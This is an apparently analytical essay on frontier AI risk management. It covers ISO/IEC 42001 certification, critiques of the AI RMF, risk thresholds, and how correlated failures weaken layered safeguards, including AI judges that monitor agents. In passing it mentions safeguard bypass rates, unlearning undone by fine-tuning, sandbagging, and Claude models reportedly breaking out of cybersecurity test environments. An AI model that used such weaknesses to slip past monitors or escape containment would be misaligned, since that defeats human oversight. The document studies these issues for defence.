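Company policies focus on capabilities, such as helping with weapons, and on tendencies, such as sandbagging. They give less weight to how people will deploy the model, which can matter just as much. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, give the example of long context, the ability to take in a lot of text at once. A developer might judge that a model learned too little biology in training to be dangerous, but a user could supply the missing knowledge by pasting in research papers. Campos and colleagues,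 most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, recommend open-ended red teaming to find such surprises, with testers free to look beyond a list of known risks. If the testers discover something serious, the developer returns to its risk analysis.

Past incidents are a limited guide to future risks. Most reports to the public databases are voluntary, so the databases over-represent events that attracted attention. They also can't include types of accidents that haven't happened yet.

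Standards also require organisations to consider how well their controls work, including how they might fail. Many AI safeguards are only a few years old, and Ziosi and colleagues say there is no scientific consensus on how to describe the effectiveness of these safeguards.

### Analysis

To analyze risk, frontier developers mostly run capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do rather than the risk it poses. These evaluations can understate a model's abilities if testers give it fewer attempts, weaker tools or less computing time than later users will. Small changes in a prompt's wording may also change the results.

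Outside reviewers could catch some of these errors, but many see only a model's outputs, and studies suggest that they miss risks as a result. Deeper access would help, but it could expose the developer's secrets, and researchers haven't agreed on how to balance access against secrecy. Keeping reviewers independent is more of a practical problem. In many early audits, the developer chose and paid the reviewer, defined the scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results.

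To get from test results to an estimate of harm, the developer needs a risk model, a step-by-step account of how the harm would come about. Nuclear engineers build theirs from two kinds of diagram. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes, and an event tree works forwards from an initial event to its possible outcomes. For AI, a simple risk model of an attack on a hospital might have four links:

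1. Source: the model can find weaknesses in computer networks and write malicious code.
2. Event: a criminal group tries to use it against a hospital.
3. Safeguard: the model refuses, a filter blocks the request, or the developer bans the account.
4. Harm: the safeguards fail, the attack shuts down the hospital's systems, and patients miss urgent treatment.

The chain shows what evidence is missing. A capability evaluation covers the source and a red-team exercise covers the safeguard, but neither shows how many groups will try an attack or how often an attack will harm patients. Real risk models also need branches, since a group that fails with one AI model may try another. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that current risk models capture enough of these interactions.

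### Evaluation

Developers differ in how they use thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues found that Meta used its thresholds as tripwires for outcomes such as stopping development, while Anthropic and OpenAI tied theirs to specific safety and security measures. This makes it hard for outsiders to compare the companies' decisions. The EU's Code of Practice also calls for a safety margin, which developers often omit, to allow for weak evaluations, bypassed safeguards, and improvements in the model after testing.

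They also tend to judge each risk separately. Suppose a developer accepts ten unrelated risks, each with a 2% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 18% per year, which the developer might not have accepted had it calculated the total. Risks are harder to add up when they involve different kinds of harm, such as financial loss and discrimination. It is also unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should rule out a model that is otherwise safe.

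In some industries, a company justifies its decision with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. Some AI developers have begun to use safety cases for particular risks. A safety case makes assumptions easier to challenge, but it can't cover dangers that nobody has identified. Ziosi and colleagues question whether a method designed for mature technology suits one that changes as quickly as AI.

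A company's decision to use a model internally may need more attention than its decision to release it. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and outsiders know little about how they approve this use.

### Mitigation

Guide 51 ranks mitigations by how reliable they are likely to be. Inherently safe design comes first because it is part of the product. Guards and protective devices come next, since they can fail or people can get around them. Information for users comes last because users may ignore it. For a machine with a blade, the designer would first try to design the machine without one, then cover the blade, and only then print a warning.

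The closest AI equivalent to leaving the blade out of a machine is filtering dangerous material from the training data. There is some evidence that filtering produces models that robustly lack complex scientific knowledge, but it works less well for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. A developer can't assume that the earliest intervention will be the most reliable, so the ranking is less useful for AI than for machines.

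"Unlearning" methods change a trained model to suppress a harmful capability in most situations, but an attacker can often bring it back by fine-tuning the model or prompting it in unusual ways. Participants in one public competition found more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven developers. Monitoring can reveal such attacks, but it reduces harm only if someone acts on the alert in time.

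The ISO process requires the developer to reassess the risk after each mitigation. Temporary fixes are most dangerous at this step because the new estimate can become outdated. If a developer tests a safeguard in March and attackers learn to defeat it in May, the March estimate is too low for the rest of the year, but the deployment decision still depends on it.

### Tolerances and paired indicators

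Campos and colleagues try to reconnect capability thresholds to harm. Their framework begins with a risk tolerance, preferably a probability and severity of harm over a period of time. If severity is hard to quantify, the developer can describe a harmful scenario in words and attach a probability to it. The developer then uses risk models to turn the tolerance into two measurable thresholds:

- A key risk indicator stands in for the size of the risk. It is usually a score on a test of dangerous capabilities, but it can also be external, such as growing use of language models in cybercrime.
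- A key control indicator stands in for the effectiveness of the mitigations, for example how often testers get past the safeguards.

Each risk threshold is paired with a control threshold. If a model reaches the risk threshold, its mitigations must reach the control threshold, and if they can't, development stops until they can. Any two of the risk tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third, so a developer with a fixed tolerance and weak safeguards can work out how capable its model may become. Campos and colleagues think this will be the usual situation, because few mitigations exist for the most serious risks.

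Control indicators cover three kinds of mitigation. Containment indicators cover security against theft, deployment indicators cover misuse and accidents, and assurance indicators cover positive evidence that a model is safe despite its dangerous capabilities. Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated a method that could give strong assurance for language models.

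They want developers to do most of this work before the final training run. Strong security takes a long time to build, and a developer that sets its thresholds before it has a finished product to sell faces less commercial pressure to relax them. Developers can use scaling laws, which relate computing power to performance, to predict which thresholds a model will cross. They still have to test the model during training in case the prediction is wrong.

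### The Shanghai framework

The Chinese state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI also built their framework on ISO's risk standards. They published it alongside the 2025 World AI Conference, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The framework covers identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance, following the ISO order fairly closely but making thresholds a separate stage.

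The website for AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* sorts risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents, and systemic risks. The project's evaluations cover seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical hazards, self-replication, and fraud by groups of agents.

For each risk, the analysis considers the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that enables it. This addresses a weakness of ordinary capability thresholds, which don't reflect that a model capable of writing malware is less dangerous in an isolated laboratory than on a public website.

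Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a yellow line as an early warning and a red line as the limit of what is tolerable. These two thresholds divide models into three zones.

| Zone | Position | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | Between the lines | Stronger mitigations and controlled deployment |
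| Red | Beyond the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both |

In that first round of tests, the Laboratory found no model beyond a red line, though most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation.

The yellow line gives a developer time to prepare, which a single threshold doesn't. Stopping at the red line is a clear commitment. But "stronger mitigations" doesn't specify how strong they need to be, and a control indicator of the kind Campos and colleagues propose would. A developer could combine the two approaches by giving each yellow line a matching target for its safeguards.

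The latest release, F1.5, includes a technical report by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), also titled *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* and last updated on 15 February 2026. It is an incremental update with newer models and benchmarks. AI45Lab's *Publications* lists the framework document separately from this safety report, so the new version number refers to the evaluations, and the thresholds may not have changed.

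### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer worries that criminals will use its next model to attack hospitals. It decides to tolerate at most a 2% chance per year that an attack shuts down a hospital's systems for more than a week, counting only attacks that would have failed without the model.

Its risk model multiplies three quantities:

1. Criminals make 40 serious attempts per year to use the model against a hospital.
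2. Some share of these attempts gets past the safeguards. This is the key control indicator.
3. Some share of the attempts that get past ends in a shutdown. This share rises with the model's ability, which the developer measures with a benchmark of network intrusion tasks. The benchmark score is the key risk indicator.

The result is the expected number of shutdowns per year. When this number is small, it nearly equals the chance of at least one shutdown that year. The developer can now calculate how good its safeguards must be at each level of ability.

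| Benchmark score | Attempts past the safeguards that end in a shutdown | Highest share of attempts that may get past |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 in 2,000 | 100% |
| 60% | 1 in 200 | 10% |
| 80% | 1 in 50 | 2.5% |

At a score of 40%, the developer could meet its tolerance with no safeguards. At 60%, it has to stop nine attempts in ten, because 40 attempts × 10% × 1 in 200 comes to 0.02 shutdowns per year, which is exactly the tolerance.

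The finished model scores 60%. In tests, a red team gets past the safeguards in 25% of attempts, which means a 5% risk per year, so the developer can't release the model. The developer adds identity checks and another filter, and the red team's success rate falls to 8%. The developer measures this rate with all the safeguards running together, since multiplying their separate failure rates would assume that they fail independently. The risk is now 1.6% per year, just within the tolerance.

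The developer also wants a safety margin, so it aims for half the tolerance, or 1%. At this level no more than 5% of attempts may get past, so 8% is too many. It therefore decides to release the model only to vetted customers, which it expects to reduce attempts from 40 to 10 per year. The estimated risk is then 0.4%, so the limited release can go ahead.

The calculation is useful even with invented numbers because it shows which changes would affect the decision. If the next model scores 80%, the same safeguards and limited release would give a risk of 1.6%. This is within the tolerance but above the developer's target, so the model would need better safeguards before training finished.

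### Where the numbers would come from

Risk tolerance is a value judgement that testing can't determine. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set it through a democratic process, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. Until then, they want developers to publish their own tolerances and explain any large departure from other industries. The EU's Code of Practice has moved partly in this direction. Measure 4.1, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) presents alongside company policies, requires signatories to establish clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk but lets them choose the thresholds. Every company that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining a tolerance.

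Developers could estimate the number of attempts from usage records, banned accounts and incident reports. These leave out anyone the developer didn't catch. They also describe earlier models, and a more capable model may attract more criminals.

The benchmark score is the easiest number to get but means little by itself. Campos and colleagues suggest building a benchmark around a real-world question, such as which tasks a model would have to complete to raise a gang's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. Experts could answer through a Delphi survey, in which they give estimates and revise them after seeing the group's answers. The developer would also need a red team at least as skilled and persistent as the gang to measure how many attempts get past the safeguards.

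The share of attempts that end in a shutdown is the least reliable estimate in the example. If the true figure at a score of 60% were 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 200, the risk of the limited release would be 4%, twice the tolerance. The experts could easily be wrong by that much about an attack that has rarely or never happened. Campos and colleagues also give a fictional example, in which a model that scores 60% on a hacking benchmark needs a certain level of security to keep the risk of $500 million in damage below 1% per year. They concede in a footnote that linking benchmark scores, security and risk in this way is still difficult and will need better methods.

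Research since late 2025 has made the estimates less arbitrary, at least for hacking. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method by Malcolm Murray and colleagues that works roughly as follows:

1. Choose representative attack scenarios and break each one into a sequence of events.
2. Estimate what would happen without AI.
3. Find benchmarks and other indicators that can stand in for AI's effect on each event.
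4. Combine the separate estimates statistically into an overall figure for the risk.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025) applies this approach to nine cybersecurity scenarios. In the hospital example, step two would separate the shutdowns that AI causes from those that criminals would have caused without it. The developer could also see which estimate adds the most uncertainty and fund research there. The approach would still depend on expert judgement wherever data is missing, and a single precise figure could hide how much of the total was guesswork. A range would show that uncertainty, but in the worked example it might well extend above the tolerance. The safety margin would then have to be much larger than a factor of two.

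The risk from hacking is also relatively easy to estimate, because criminals attacked hospitals long before language models existed, and those attacks provide a baseline. Loss of control has no comparable history. Anthropic's simulated cyber exercise could serve as a key risk indicator for an agent that breaks its limits, but a developer would still need to estimate how often such situations arise in ordinary use and how much harm would follow.

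## What ISO certificates and audits of the standards show

A developer that can't reliably quantify its risks can still get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for how it manages them if it passes an audit. Researchers have also audited the standards themselves to see how much protection a company would get by following them.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks

The requirements are in Clauses 4 to 10. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) splits these clauses into single obligations and produces 159 audit questions. The evidence in this table is invented to illustrate what a frontier developer might show an auditor.

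| Clause | Subject | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context of the organisation | A statement of which teams and AI systems the management system covers |
| 5 | Leadership | An AI policy that senior managers have approved, with named people responsible for it |
| 6 | Planning | A risk assessment and a plan for treating the risks |
| 7 | Support | Training records for the staff who run evaluations |
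| 8 | Operation | Records that staff carried out the planned assessments before a release |
| 9 | Performance evaluation | Reports from internal audits and management reviews |
| 10 | Improvement | A log of failures, with the cause and correction of each |

The 38 controls in Annex A cover areas such as data, the AI system life cycle and supplier relations. A company doesn't have to adopt all of them. It compares its own controls with the annex and writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving out the others. The auditor checks the justifications and looks for evidence that the company carries out the controls it lists. Two certified companies can therefore have quite different safeguards, and an outsider can't tell which safeguards a company has without seeing its statement.

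According to Dhiman, the company also has to assess the impact of systems that could greatly affect individuals, groups or society, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, explains how. This is the part of the audit closest to public safety, but the company writes the assessment itself. Suppose a developer finds that its new model would give some help to a person making a pathogen, and its managers accept the risk. The auditor can check that qualified staff did the assessment and that the managers considered it before the release. But the standard sets no limit on risk, so the auditor has no criterion for judging their decision.

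Accredited bodies issue the certificates, which typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year. A frontier developer may release several models in that time.

### What a certificate says about a model

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that a company has a working process for managing AI, in which someone is responsible, staff record the risks, and failures lead to corrections. The certificate is useful, but as Surve and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that any particular model is safe or secure.

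An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate also does not certify a company's products, processes or services, and auditors sometimes print this on the certificate. The certificate issued to the software company OnSolve (2021) includes a disclaimer that it "shall in no way imply" that the company's products, processes or services are certified, even those within the certificate's scope.

In October 2023, a vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath it. Surve and colleagues trace the accident to problems with perception, decision-making, human oversight and the company's governance. An auditor of the management system could have checked whether Cruise had a procedure for reporting incidents, but finding the flaw in the manoeuvre would have required a technical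 test of the vehicle.

Surve and colleagues also tried to measure how far conformity can differ from strong assurance. They wrote audit evidence for a fictional company with a fleet of autonomous vehicles, then scored how well it carried out, monitored and improved each practice. The company conformed on 89.9% of the audit items, but only 34.3% of the conforming items reached their high-assurance category. That share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2% under other definitions of the category. These figures illustrate the method but don't measure how real certified companies perform.

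Frontier developers seek these certificates. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Four break-ins by its models during cybersecurity tests came to light in 2026, within a certificate's usual three-year term. An audit of a management system doesn't normally include testing whether a particular exercise has an open internet connection, so the break-ins don't mean that the auditors made a mistake. For the same reason, the certificate wasn't evidence for customers that Claude would stay inside its test environments.

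### The SolarWinds example

Critics of certification sometimes cite SolarWinds as a company that held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate while attackers controlled its build system, which turns source code into finished software. The attack itself is well documented. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), lax access controls and weak monitoring helped the attackers get in during 2019. They added a backdoor to the Orion product, and SolarWinds signed the altered updates with its own code-signing certificates. Confirmed compromises date back to March 2020, according to the Center for Internet Security's *The SolarWinds Cyber-Attack*. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor while investigating a breach of its own network and announced it that December.

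It is much harder to confirm that SolarWinds was certified at the time of the attack. Its *Trust Center* lists an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covering the operation and support of its products, but the entry refers to a 2025 edition of a companion standard, so it was written years after the attack. In an undated thread on the company's user forum, *is solarwinds iso 27001 compliant*, a reply mentions certification only for a backup product. Neither page shows that SolarWinds had a certificate covering Orion or its build system in 2019 or 2020. Without better evidence, the case doesn't prove that ISO/IEC 27001 certification failed.

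The attack is still a useful warning. The genuine digital signature on the Orion update proved that the file came from SolarWinds, but not that it was harmless. Readers can easily make the same mistake with a management-system certificate, by taking a true statement about a company's process as a statement about its product. The backup product suggests a second mistake, assuming that a certificate for one part of a company covers the rest.

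### Four frameworks and language models

A company might also choose the wrong standard for the job. McIntosh, Susnjak and colleagues (2024), in *From COBIT to ISO 42001*, compared how ready four frameworks were for companies that use large language models. Besides the draft of CSF 2.0 and the two ISO standards, they included COBIT 2019, a framework for governing a company's information technology. They chose seven areas of security work, such as incident response and staff training, and gave each framework a pass or fail on three questions in each area:

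- Does the framework leave room to use language models for this work?
- Does it deal with the risks of doing so?
- Does it fit the draft EU AI Act?

| Framework | Opportunities | Risks | Draft AI Act | Where it passed on risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSF 2.0 (draft) | 5/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 | Policy checks |
| COBIT 2019 | 6/7 | 2/7 | 6/7 | Real-time analysis, data security |
| ISO 27001:2022 | 7/7 | 2/7 | 3/7 | Training, policy checks |
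| ISO 42001:2023 | 7/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | Data security, monitoring, incident response, training |

ISO 42001, the only one of the four frameworks written for AI, did best on risks. It still failed on misleading output, bias in real-time analysis and the danger that a model drafts internal rules that break the law. None of the four adequately addressed hallucination, when a model produces plausible but false content. McIntosh and colleagues recommend measures such as confidence scores and review by human experts.

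The lead author did the first analysis. The researchers then gave GPT-4 and Claude the conclusions and the relevant text, and asked them to check the conclusions. If either model rejected one, the analysis started again, even when the rejection looked like a hallucination. Once both models agreed, two independent experts reviewed the result, and if they rejected it, the lead author returned to the texts. Because this process can end only in agreement, the number of rejections along the way would be better evidence than the final consensus. The models also saw each conclusion before judging it, which may have made them more likely to agree.

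The CSF is scored as passing five of the seven areas for opportunities, but the written findings describe failures in three, which leaves four passes. Several control numbers cited for ISO 27001:2022, such as A.16.1 for incidents, come from the 2013 edition.

A more serious problem is that a pass means different things for opportunities and for risks. ISO 27001, which doesn't mention language models, passes all seven areas on opportunities because its general controls are flexible enough to accommodate them, but fails five areas on risks largely because it lacks specific controls for them. If the researchers had applied the same rule to both, the gap would probably have been much smaller.

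Some of the comparison is also out of date. NIST published the final CSF 2.0 in the month the paper came out, and has since drafted a Cyber AI Profile for it. The AI Act column is the least useful now because it is based on a draft. EU legislators adopted the final Act in June 2024 with separate duties for general-purpose models, and those duties began to apply in August 2025. Monitoring after release also moved from Article 61 to Article 72. The finding on ISO 42001 is less out of date, because the 2023 version of the standard is still current and ISO has mostly added companion documents.

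### A count of faults in the AI RMF

In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) reviewed three AI governance documents line by line to assess how well they protect a system when organisations use them as security guidance. The documents were the AI RMF, a UK data-protection toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). The study's best-known result is that the AI RMF leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed.

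Five researchers first read each document independently. They noted every "security concern", meaning a recommendation that could weaken security if followed as written, and dropped any they couldn't agree on. Their agreement was high, between 0.84 and 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Four industry experts then spent about an hour each reviewing a selection of the concerns, mostly the more serious ones. A concern was kept only if at least three of the four supported it.

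The researchers report 136 concerns, 78 of them in the AI RMF. Many are complaints about vagueness, for instance that the AI RMF doesn't define "acceptable limits" or explain how often "regular tracking" should happen. The researchers rated the probability and severity of each concern and combined the ratings into several metrics.

| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Risk Score of one concern | Probability (1 to 5) × impact (1 to 4) |
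| Risk Severity Index | Sum of all Risk Scores ÷ number of concerns |
| Root Cause Vulnerability Score of one cause | Sum of the Risk Scores with that cause ÷ sum of all Risk Scores |
| Attack Vector Potential Index | For each cause, its share of the concerns × its Root Cause Vulnerability Score, added up over all causes |
| Compliance-Security Gap Percentage | Concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns × 100 |

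#### Recomputing the gap

The 69.23% figure is called a Compliance-Security Gap Percentage, but its formula doesn't match that name. A risk counts as "unaddressed" if the researchers rated it high or extremely high. Every item they rated is a fault they found in the AI RMF, so the percentage measures how serious they thought those faults were. They didn't check the AI RMF against a separate list of threats.

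The figure also doesn't match the paper's own counts. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* lists 19 extremely high concerns and 30 high ones for the AI RMF, which is 49 out of 78, or 62.8%.

| Document | Concerns | High or extremely high | Recomputed gap | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80.00% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.00% |

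The recomputed figures are almost identical, so they give little support to the claim that the ICO toolkit has the largest gap. The mismatch may arise partly because the paper uses two rules for rating concerns. A concern that is "likely" and of moderate severity counts as high under the formula but as medium in the rating matrix. This can't explain the whole mismatch, because the discussion section gives a third figure for the AI RMF, 56.41%. One table also swaps the labels of the AI RMF and ALTAI, though the text makes clear which document has 78 concerns.

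#### The other metrics

A document's Root Cause Vulnerability Scores always add up to 1, so their average depends only on how many causes the document has concerns under. The AI RMF and the ICO toolkit each have concerns under four causes and average 0.25, while ALTAI has concerns under three and averages 0.33. Madhavan and colleagues publish these same averages and treat ALTAI's higher one as a sign of weakness.

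The Attack Vector Potential Index mostly measures how unevenly the concerns fall across the causes. The AI RMF has 32 concerns about under-defined processes, 20 about ambiguous wording, 16 about data and 10 about controls that nobody could enforce. If all the concerns had the same Risk Score, the index would be the sum of the squared shares:

(32/78)² + (20/78)² + (16/78)² + (10/78)² = 0.29

The published value is also 0.29. The same shortcut reproduces the published values for the ICO toolkit (0.30) and ALTAI (0.51). ALTAI therefore seems to have the "highest vulnerability to attack vectors" mainly because the researchers put 19 of its 28 concerns under one heading.

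#### How much depends on the list

The percentages depend on how the researchers wrote their list. If they had noted another 22 trivial faults in the AI RMF, the list would have 100 concerns, 49 of them serious, and the gap would fall to 49% without any change to the framework. Splitting one serious concern into two would raise the gap. The researchers concede that their ratings are subjective and that they didn't account for concerns they might have missed.

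The total of 136 issues is also hard to interpret without a comparison. An earlier audit by Stevens and colleagues, which supplied the method, found 148 issues in three digital-security standards. A careful audit of any three documents of this kind might find a hundred or more. Because NIST refers users of the AI RMF to the CSF for cybersecurity, an audit of the AI RMF alone will also count as missing some things that NIST covers elsewhere.

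The arithmetic doesn't affect the underlying complaint that organisations rely on these documents for security, though they were written mainly for other purposes. Madhavan and colleagues state that they are not claiming the frameworks fail at their original aims.

### One system, three verdicts

Dhiman compares the purposes of the AI Act, the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 rather than scoring them. Many companies use tables that match clauses in one document to articles in another, as if the documents were interchangeable. Dhiman finds a lot of overlap, for example on documentation and human oversight, but also differences that no table can remove.

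| | EU AI Act | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding law | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary standard with certification |
| Subject | AI systems, and the companies that supply or use them | Risk management through a system's life | An organisation's management system |
| How it treats risk | Mostly by whether a system's intended purpose is on a list | By measuring risk in context | By assessing the organisation's risks and the system's impact |
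| Evidence | Conformity assessment, technical documentation | The organisation's own records | Certificate, Statement of Applicability, audit trail |

The AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so a bank's AI system for scoring loan applicants is high-risk. The bank may also follow the AI RMF, measure the remaining risk and find it low, while holding a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. All three results can be correct, and Dhiman recommends recording each one separately so that a low risk measurement isn't treated as a substitute for a legal duty.

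Dhiman calls treating the certificate as proof of compliance with the AI Act "a category error with liability consequences." Under Article 40 of the Act, however, a company that meets an officially harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Those standards are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

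Colorado's original AI Act recognised two voluntary documents, the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, as a basis for an affirmative defence, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

### Should the standards be more specific?

Defenders of these documents reply to both audits that the texts describe processes and outcomes and leave the choice of controls to the user. Madhavan and colleagues asked their experts whether an organisation would be vulnerable if it followed a document strictly "without additional measures". NIST expects organisations to take additional measures, because it writes for everyone from hospitals to software companies. A weekly tracking requirement in the AI RMF, for example, could be far too infrequent for an agent with network access and a waste of time for a tool that forecasts office supplies. Detailed rules also go out of date, and a hallucination control written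 for the chatbots of early 2024 might not suit today's agents.

The reply is a good defense of the documents, since a detail left out on purpose isn't a fault if the user can supply it. But this flexibility also weakens the certificate. If each company chooses its own controls, conformity can't guarantee any particular safeguard. A company that defends the standard as flexible therefore can't also present its certificate as proof of strong protection.

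Control overlays could supply the missing detail once NIST finishes them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, still lists AI security standards as something to establish. It calls for standards that specify which components need protection, against which threats, and how much protection is adequate, which is probably the hardest of the three to decide.

McIntosh and colleagues cite several studies that found little empirical evidence that cybersecurity frameworks improve security. Testing whether the standards work would require comparing incidents at companies that follow a framework with incidents at similar companies that don't, rather than reading the standards more closely. Even then, certified companies may already be richer or more careful, which would distort the comparison, and there are too few frontier developers to make it reliable. For now, outsiders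 can better judge a developer's certificate by asking for its scope, the Statement of Applicability and the results of technical tests on the controls listed in that statement.

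## Whether the layers fail independently

A technical test of one control measures how often that control misses an attempt, but not how often all of a developer's controls miss the same attempt. Defence in depth works only if the second rate is much lower than the first.

### The product rule and the beta factor

If layers fail independently, the chance that they all miss an attempt is the product of their miss rates. Three layers that each miss 10% of attempts would together miss 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats this multiplication as the claim behind layering, but warns that it needs correcting when the layers don't fail independently.

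How much layering reduces risk can depend heavily on whether the layers fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and a single technique with a 1% failure rate would fail a tenth as often.

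Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model for cases in between. Beta (β) is the share of each layer's failures that have a common cause, which defeats every layer at once. The rest are independent. For n layers that each miss a share p of attempts, the joint miss rate is roughly:

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If three layers each miss 10% of attempts and β is 20%, the common cause defeats all three on 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, of attempts. Each layer also misses 8% independently, and all three do so together on 0.08³, or about 0.05%. The total is about 2.05%, roughly twenty times the 0.1% that the product rule gives.

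| Layers | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate if β is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

Adding a fourth similar layer barely helps. Halving β to 10% would lower the three-layer figure to 1.07%, so a developer that can fund only one improvement should probably make its existing layers more independent. The model is crude because a real common cause may defeat two layers and leave the third working.

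### Repeated attempts

A small miss rate gives less protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt gets through with probability q, the chance that at least one of N attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

| Attempts | If 0.1% get through | If 2.05% get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 18.7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 87.4% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | Almost 100% |

An attacker reaches even odds after 693 attempts in the first case and after 34 in the second.

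The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that earlier attempts don't affect later ones, but neither assumption is quite true. An attacker who learns from failures will do better than the table shows, while one who sends the same request to a fixed filter a thousand times will get the same answer each time. The developer can also limit N. If it bans a user after ten blocked attempts and the ban holds, the first row of the table applies, even to a very patient attacker.

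### Fukushima

At Fukushima Daiichi, the earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the external power lines, and the emergency diesel generators started as designed. About 50 minutes later, the tsunami flooded the low-lying rooms that held most of the generators, several of the batteries, and much of the switchgear that distributes power. A few generators stayed dry but could not supply power because their switchgear had flooded. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept working, and the operators used it to cool Units 5 and 6.

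Routine tests of the generators would have shown occasional failures to start, usually in one machine at a time, so an engineer who estimated β from those records would have got a low figure. But the chance of losing nearly all the generators together was roughly the chance of a large enough wave, which generator tests don't measure. A developer that estimates β from everyday logs has the same problem, because the event that would defeat all its safeguards may not have happened yet.

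### Safeguards built on similar models

The most obvious common cause of failure in frontier AI is that many safeguards are themselves AI models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is typical to use one frontier agent to monitor another. If both learned from much the same data, they may have the same blind spots.

The best direct evidence comes from Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026). Yang tested five gates that check an agent's proposed action before it runs. One gate used 174 fixed rules to match patterns in the action's text. The other four were language models acting as judges, three of them from one vendor. Yang ran all five gates on the same 1,119 actions, 560 of which they should have blocked.

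| Pair of gates | Separate miss rates | Predicted if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang doesn't fit the beta-factor model to these results, but the figures for the two judges imply a β of about 46%. For comparison, the scoring method for hardware in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, gives values up to about 10%.

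Yang also calculates how many independent layers would give the same protection as each set of gates. If referring an action to a human doesn't count as stopping it, any two judges are worth about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and all four are worth only 1.65. The rules plus one judge are worth 1.9 to 2.1.

Using judges from different vendors made little difference. When Yang added a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, pairing it with each of the other judges was equivalent to 1.26 to 1.34 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of judges from the same vendor. Developers may not get the diversity from using two vendors' language models that a nuclear plant can get, to some extent, from using two manufacturers' pumps.

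Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges, which is encouraging but weaker than showing independence, and a formal test failed to establish independence. The rules also missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set about cloud services and similar topics that they weren't written for. On a separate set from another team, where every gate missed most cases, the rules and judges were only about midway between complete overlap and independence. No attacker adapted to the gates in any of these tests, so the figures don't cover someone who looks for actions that all of the gates miss.

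#### Shared difficulty

Layers can fail together without sharing any design, because some attempts are harder to catch. If three layers each miss 2% of ordinary attempts and 82% of hard ones, and one attempt in ten is hard, each layer's average miss rate is 10%. Even if the layers fail independently on any given attempt, all three miss the same 5.5% or so of attempts, because a hard attempt gets past all of them 55% of the time (0.82³). Multiplying the three average miss rates, as the product rule does, would give only 0.1%.

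The statisticians Eckhardt and Lee made this point about software decades ago. Yang estimated that difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' overlap, depending on how difficulty was measured and what counted as a miss. The rest of the overlap therefore doesn't prove that shared training is to blame. The practical result for the developer is much the same, since replacing one judge with an unrelated one won't help if the same cases are hard for both.

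#### Evidence from other tasks

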